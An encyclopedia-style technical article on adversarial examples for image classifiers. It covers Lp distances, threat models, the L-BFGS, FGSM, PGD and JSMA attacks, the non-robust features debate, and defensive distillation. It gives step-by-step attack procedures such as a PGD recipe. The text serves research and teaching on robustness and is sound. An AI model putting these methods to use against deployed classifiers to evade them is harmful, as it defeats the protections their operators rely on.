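# Lp-bounded adversarial examples and the adaptive attacks that broke defences against them

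## Adversarial examples, Lp distances and threat models

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported the effect in deep neural networks and named it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni et al., 2026) traces the general idea back to work in the mid-2000s on getting spam past filters.

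Research since then has gone into attacks, which are procedures for finding adversarial examples, and defences, which are changes to a model, its training or the incoming image that are meant to make such examples harder to find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most proposed defences soon turn out not to work as claimed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judged neural networks far less robust than human vision.

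### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. For a greyscale picture of h by w pixels, the list has h × w entries, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour picture has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image with n entries is therefore a vector x in [0,1]ⁿ. Image files usually store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why fractions such as 8/255 are common in this literature.

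Most of the experiments use three datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, reserves 10,000 of them for testing. The most widely used subset of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

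The classifiers in question are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training. The chain ends in one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, z₁ to zₘ. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

For instance, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

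A loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In the example above, the cross-entropy is about 0.13 if the first class is correct and about 2.13 if the second is.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. For a small change δ to the image, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ, so an attacker can use the signs of the gradient entries to choose which way to change every value at once.

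### The definition and the distances

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the definition as three conditions. Let C(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, y the correct label, and D some measure of distance. An image x′ is an adversarial example made from x if

C(x) = y, C(x′) ≠ y, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Every entry of the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. Some authors drop the condition C(x) = y, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error even with no perturbation.

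The limit on distance does the real work. Without it an attacker could simply paste in a photograph of something else. What everybody would like to require is that a person would still give x′ the same label, but nobody can write that as a formula, so the field uses a distance, nearly always one from the Lp family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three Lp distances in common use. L2 is Euclidean length. L∞, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest change to any single value, and it doesn't limit how many values change. L0 is the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if all three of its values change, whereas Sharif and colleagues count each value separately, so L0 figures for colour images depend on which method was used.

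The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can differ widely for the same change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attacker moves every value up or down by 8/255, the L∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The L0 distance is as large as it can be, because every pixel has changed. If the attacker instead switches a single pixel of a greyscale image from black to white, all three distances equal 1.

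| Perturbation | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of a CIFAR-10 image moved by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One greyscale pixel switched from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image | 1,024 | 55.43 | 1 |

Which of the first two perturbations is smaller depends on the distance used. Under L∞, the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger than the shift of 8/255 in every value; under L2, it is a little over half the size. L2 length also depends on the size of the image: on a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, the same shift of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 12.2. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore has no clear meaning unless it gives both the distance and the budget, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes both part of the specification. For CIFAR-10, the most common choice is L∞ with a budget of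 8/255, which some papers write as 0.031.

### Why the distances are only rough stand-ins for perception

None of these distances measures how similar two images look to people, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that they look alike, nor a large one that they look different. Slightly rotating or shifting a small image changes nearly every pixel value but barely changes how it looks. For two CIFAR-10 images changed this way, Sharif and colleagues report L2 distances of at least 15.83 and L∞ distances of at least 0.87, far outside any normal perturbation budget.

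An image can also become a picture of something else while staying within a small budget. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people. One of the team edited MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average, and viewers then gave the original digit only 3% of the time. Other viewers gave the original digit 97% of the time for ordinary adversarial examples, in which an algorithm had changed about as many pixels. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, viewers' accuracy fell from 91% to 36% when the researchers chose perturbations to make the image look unlike the original. That budget is about three times the usual 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller ones might not fool people. The results are stronger evidence against Lp distance as a definition of similarity than against experiments that use small budgets.

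Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found that no Lp distance matched human vision, whatever the value of p. If s values of an image all change by the same amount a, the Lp distance is a × s^(1/p), wherever in the picture those values lie. The paper tested 288 changed values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered across the picture or gathered around the cat's eyes. At the same strength, both sets of changes have the same Lp distance, but the 42 participants who passed the attention checks noticed the scattered changes at a median strength of 62, on the scale from 0 to 255, and the changes around the eyes at 37.

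A more sophisticated distance formula is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also proved that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

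*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes Lp distances as still widespread, though it calls their relation to human perception "not straightforward". Carlini and colleagues make the best case for using them. They argue that a numerical limit on the change produces a claim that an experiment can refute, and that a model that fails against such restricted changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted, more realistic attacker. However, classifiers that resist Lp-bounded changes can still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

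### What the attacker wants and knows

The distance and the budget are one part of a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's permitted actions, goal and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, which is harder. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because a classifier that resists them also resists targeted ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that attack papers therefore tend to use targeted attacks and defence papers untargeted ones, since each reports the stronger result. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are closely related, and mistaking a German shepherd for a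 Doberman may mean very little.

A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and the details of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers while classifying, Athalye and colleagues allow the attacker to know their distribution but not the particular values drawn. A black-box attacker can only send images to the model and see its outputs, or build adversarial examples on another model and hope they also work on this one.

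Adversarial examples computed for one model often fool another, which is known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on MNIST. Adversarial examples computed for a simple linear classifier also fooled a network with two hidden layers 48% of the time, while random noise about twice as strong fooled that network only 5% of the time. Examples computed for a different linear classifier, with smaller perturbations, fooled the same network 2% of the time.

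### Adaptive attacks

Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A defence may still use secrets, as a cipher uses a secret key, if the defender can replace them easily and the attacker can't work them out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

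An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. It may need a new loss, a different way of computing gradients, or a focus on the one component that matters. Running a standard attack with its default settings is not enough, because its inventors tuned it on earlier models. It may fail on a new defence only because the defence disrupts how the attack works. Gradient masking, which leaves the attacker without useful gradients although the adversarial examples still exist, is the typical case. Carlini and colleagues criticise evaluations that stop at standard attacks, and consider resistance to an attacker who does not know about the defence a bare minimum that proves almost nothing.

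Adaptive attackers have to keep to the stated threat model. If researchers claim that a defence is robust to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example that exceeds that L2 budget does not refute that claim, even if it is small under L∞, though it may still be worth publishing.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

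Nobody can compute the strict figure by checking every allowed perturbation. Even if each value could only go up or down by the full budget, one CIFAR-10 image would have 2 to the power 3,072 perturbed versions. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. So researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the classifier still gets right under all of them. Published robust accuracies are nearly always measured this way.

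One attack that succeeds within the threat model therefore refutes a claim of robustness, however many attacks failed before it. A failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to find only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. A measured robust accuracy of 60% is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. A better attack may lower the estimate, but no further attack on the same model and test images can raise it.

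A mathematical proof instead gives a lower bound, so no attack within the budget can push accuracy on the images the proof covers below that level. Certified defences are classifiers designed to make such proofs feasible, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues found that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness. The guarantee is also limited by how well the distance reflects the changes people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% within an L∞ budget of 0.4. They altered images within that budget, aiming to change the digit that people see. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

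## The first attacks: L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

The first attack on deep networks treated the making of an adversarial example as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues chose an image x and a wrong label l, then looked for the smallest perturbation r that made the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

A label jumps abruptly from one class to another, so the condition f(x + r) = l offers no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with a loss that falls as the network gives l more probability:

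minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

For each trial value of the constant c, they solved this second problem with L-BFGS, a standard numerical method that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients. They then checked whether the label had changed and tried another c. The attack is named after L-BFGS.

The paper describes this search as finding the minimum c that succeeds, which can't be right as the formula stands. Because c multiplies the distance, a larger c penalises large perturbations more heavily. When c is very small, the image can change enormously, which nearly always produces the label l, and when c is very large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label. The smallest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still works. "Minimum c" would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead. Carlini and Wagner restate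 the step as a search for the c that gives the adversarial example of minimum distance. The result is still approximate, because the penalty method is exact only for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

The attack worked on every model Szegedy and colleagues tried, and it reduced six MNIST models to 0% accuracy. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. The average needed on MNIST ranged from 0.058, for a small network with two hidden layers, to 0.14, for a linear classifier with an extreme penalty on large weights. Multiplying by √784 = 28 turns these into L2 lengths of about 1.6 and 3.9. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was only 0.0065. In the examples they published, which they picked at random, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

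Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

The same paper bounded how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. These are worst-case bounds, so their size doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though small bounds would have ruled them out.

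### Evasion attacks and early evidence of transfer

Computer security researchers developed gradient-based attacks independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) lowered a classifier's "malicious" score by small gradient steps. Whenever the altered input went beyond the permitted distance, they moved it back to the edge of that limit. They tried this on handwritten digits and on a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting it, so the attack only added them. A linear detector almost always missed a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

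Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the network's score, which is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack stopped after a few steps for lack of a gradient. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones allowed the attack to continue. The apparent robustness was therefore at least partly an early case of gradient masking.

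They also attacked detectors without using the detectors' weights. They trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target detector and computed the attack on the substitute. This attack succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge of the target.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer of this kind between all six of their MNIST models. Models had error rates of 2% to 87% on examples made for a different model, but these rates can include errors that the models also made on unaltered digits. The most heavily penalised linear classifier got 21.2% of the unaltered training digits wrong, and four of the five sets of adversarial examples made for other models raised that to no more than 24.8%. The evidence of transfer was clearer for a network with layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the unaltered digits but misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a network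 with two hidden layers of 200 units.

A second experiment tested whether transfer depended on shared training data. The researchers split the MNIST training set into halves of 30,000 images each. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half and network C, built like A, on the other. All three had error rates of about 2% on unaltered test images.

| Perturbation of the test images | Average size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
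|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

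The smallest perturbation that fools one network usually doesn't fool another. Enlarging it in the same direction makes it much more likely to fool the second network, even when the two networks share no training images. Any explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for why separately trained networks are vulnerable in the same directions.

### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

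Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, just as rational numbers lie close to every real number. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler cause, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the image values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving each value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

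ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The L∞ distance remains ε however many values the image has, while the effect grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear model's weights are all either 0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255, a perturbation that matches the signs of the weights shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the perturbation's signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Random noise is therefore a poor attack: the aligned perturbation is about 55 times as effective, although both have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

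A deep network is not linear overall, but many of its parts are. A common one, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Designers favour such parts because they make training easier. If the loss is roughly linear close to an image, its change is again a weighted sum, with the gradient entries as weights, so the best perturbation within an L∞ budget is ε times their signs:

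x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one gradient, whereas L-BFGS needs many for every trial value of c. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step. FGSM does not minimise the perturbation, since it normally moves every value by the whole budget.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
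|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the raw pixels | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large, but the paper argues that people can still read the digits easily because they are almost purely black and white. The CIFAR-10 figure uses an ε of 0.1 on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with the usual 8/255.

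The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation, and the paper gives further evidence. As an MNIST image moved along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This would not happen if adversarial examples lay only in rare, isolated pockets. Averaging 12 maxout networks hardly helped. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made against one member.

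Goodfellow and colleagues also explained transfer by linearity. If networks trained for the same task all resemble one linear classifier, a perturbation aligned with its weights should work on all of them, and they should tend to make the same mistake. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and showed them to two simpler classifiers: a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its logits, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades with distance from stored points. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Linearity seems to explain a good share of transfer, though Goodfellow and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain all of it.

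### From one step to many

FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original image. Over a larger distance the gradient changes, and a sign that was right at the start may be wrong further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

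The basic iterative method, also known as iterative gradient sign, clips every pixel value to keep it within ε of the original and within the legal range. On the scale from 0 to 255, the step size α was 1 and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8, this gave 10 steps, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region.

They compared the iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tried, but larger budgets barely reduced it further until ε reached 32, and the largest ones made the images unrecognizable to people too. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48. A targeted version, which aimed for the label the classifier considered least likely for the original image, made it misclassify most images even at fairly small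 budgets.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD, a general technique for optimising a function within a restricted region. They also started from random points inside the budget instead of always from the original image. For an L∞ budget, one run goes as follows:

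1. Add to each image value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Return any value more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a value that was originally 0.500 may start at 0.520 and rise to about 0.528. The next step would take it to 0.536, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it at 0.531. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves down again, a correction that FGSM cannot make.

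Under an L2 budget, the best direction for a small step is the gradient itself rather than its signs. The attacker rescales the gradient to length α and adds it to the image. If the total perturbation δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, with a budget of 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.625, each entry shrinks to 80% of its size. Clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards may shorten the perturbation but cannot lengthen it.

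PGD can stop at a local maximum where the loss is far below its highest value. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points, but for any one image the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would do significantly better than PGD, though they acknowledged that much higher isolated maxima may exist. The conjecture covers only attacks that follow gradients, so it can't be used to show that a defence that makes gradients useless is robust.

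More steps and restarts still lower accuracy somewhat. On an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts. An evaluation using only FGSM would have missed more than half of the errors that the 100-step attack found.

### Where the linear explanation falls short

The PGD experiments also found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image. If the loss were linear there, such a perturbation would lower it. Mądry and colleagues found that larger adversarial perturbations aligned less closely with the gradient. For smaller budgets, however, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. The linear explanation therefore works well for small perturbations but less well for large ones.

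Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but not why training gives weight to such faint patterns or why separate networks learn the same ones. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the shared weights to the ability of learning algorithms to generalise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed that remark into a theory that the faint patterns are useful, so training for accuracy encourages a network to rely on them.

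### Predictive features that people do not see

In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

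A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in an image is on average 0.01 higher in one class than in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. Nobody could see that difference, but the sum of all the values separates the classes with about 99.7% accuracy. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the sum by more than three times the gap between the class averages, which reverses the classification.

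To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to push every training image towards a wrong label, within an L2 budget of 0.5. They gave each altered image that wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog is labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set in the normal way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

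| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, a second network should have learned nothing from them about real frogs. The lower figures in the last row come from a harder test, in which the training data labels every dog as a frog. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs frogs and score badly on the real labels. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one only 16.2%.

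In a companion experiment, the researchers took a network trained to resist attacks and built new training images that kept only the features the network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.85% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% under attack for a classifier trained on the original images. Changing only the training data therefore produced some robustness, though much less than that of the network that supplied the features, which had 70.9% accuracy under attack.

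On this account, adversarial examples should transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the CIFAR-10 set with labels shifted to the next class. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, though five designs is a small sample.

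### Objections and replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of the published replies to the paper, Goh (2019) showed that the perturbations also contain weak robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled images. The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), responded in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the shifted-label experiment to rule this out, because its robust features would lead a classifier to the wrong label.

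In another reply, Eric Wallace described the second network as copying the first one through its mistakes, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted much of this. If a network links green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass a frog, and a second network trained on that label can learn the same link. But they thought the copying works only because the copied features are useful on real images.

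The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is weaker than the experiments. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) meets the definition by combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The original team agreed but replied that an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the result would not have learned to classify real images.

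The claim that people cannot make sense of these features may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed a machine's labels for adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most damaging objection to the paper's title. Nakkiran changed the PGD loss so that each perturbation had to fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others kept giving the correct label. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted labels, because it had learned the visible content of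 the images and nothing useful from the perturbations.

His comparison run with ordinary PGD also weakens the claim that networks prefer non-robust features. Under the L∞ budget, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite order under L2. How much a network relies on the hidden features evidently depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

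Nakkiran added a dataset on which overfitting alone, without fragile features, makes a network vulnerable. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, while one trained for a single pass through the data was robust.

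Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not all of them, so better training that removes overfitting will not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer, which is what their theory predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

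## The Carlini–Wagner attacks and how they defeated defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a training method meant to make a classifier resist gradient-based attacks. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that it cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from about 95% to under 0.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. Against distilled networks, all three found an adversarial example for every image tested.

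### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels each training image with a probability for every class, and a smaller network trains on those labels, which contain more information than the correct class alone. If the first network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Defensive distillation uses the same architecture for both networks, because its aim is resistance to attack rather than a smaller model.

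The method adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 at T = 1, but 0.491, 0.329 and 0.180 at T = 5. At T = 100 each class gets about a third. The order of the classes stays the same at every temperature.

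The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images and at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

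Papernot and colleagues argued that this should help partly because ordinary labels push a network towards total confidence in one class even when an image resembles two, while probabilities discourage it from fitting the training images too tightly. They conceded that a second network that learned its labels perfectly would reproduce the first, so any benefit depended on imperfect training.

The other reason concerned gradients. At temperature T, the rate at which the probability of class i changes with pixel value xⱼ is

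∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The factor 1/T makes the network less sensitive to its input as the temperature rises. The finished classifier runs at T = 1, where the factor has no effect, but the paper argued that training had already built the lower sensitivity into the weights. It called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis. The formula shows a reduction only if the logits stay the same size, and nothing in the training ensures that.

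### JSMA, DeepFool and the evidence for the defence

The main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had introduced. JSMA is a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. For every pair of pixels, it computes α, the rate at which the target class's score rises as both pixels get brighter, and β, the same rate for all the other classes added together. It considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, chooses the pair with the largest −αβ, and sets both pixels to their maximum. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats the process until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels changed.

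JSMA uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has rates of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and another has −0.5 and −6. Each fails one condition, but their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both. On an undefended MNIST network, JSMA succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

To test distillation, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes. They counted an attempt as a failure if it had to change more than 112 values, a seventh of those in an MNIST image.

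| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 1.37 points of its starting values of 99.51% on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10. In a follow-up note, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) extended the result to FGSM. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% on one distilled at T = 100.

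The 2015 paper also measured gradients. Without distillation, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With distillation at T = 100, that number rose to 7,908. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that distillation had made the classifier smoother. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, so for most images the gradient had in effect disappeared. A function with no slope at one point can still drop sharply a short distance away.

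They also argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network and an attacker who knew about the defence had no obvious way to exploit that knowledge. They considered the distilled networks' greater confidence an advantage too. On CIFAR-10, average confidence rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20.

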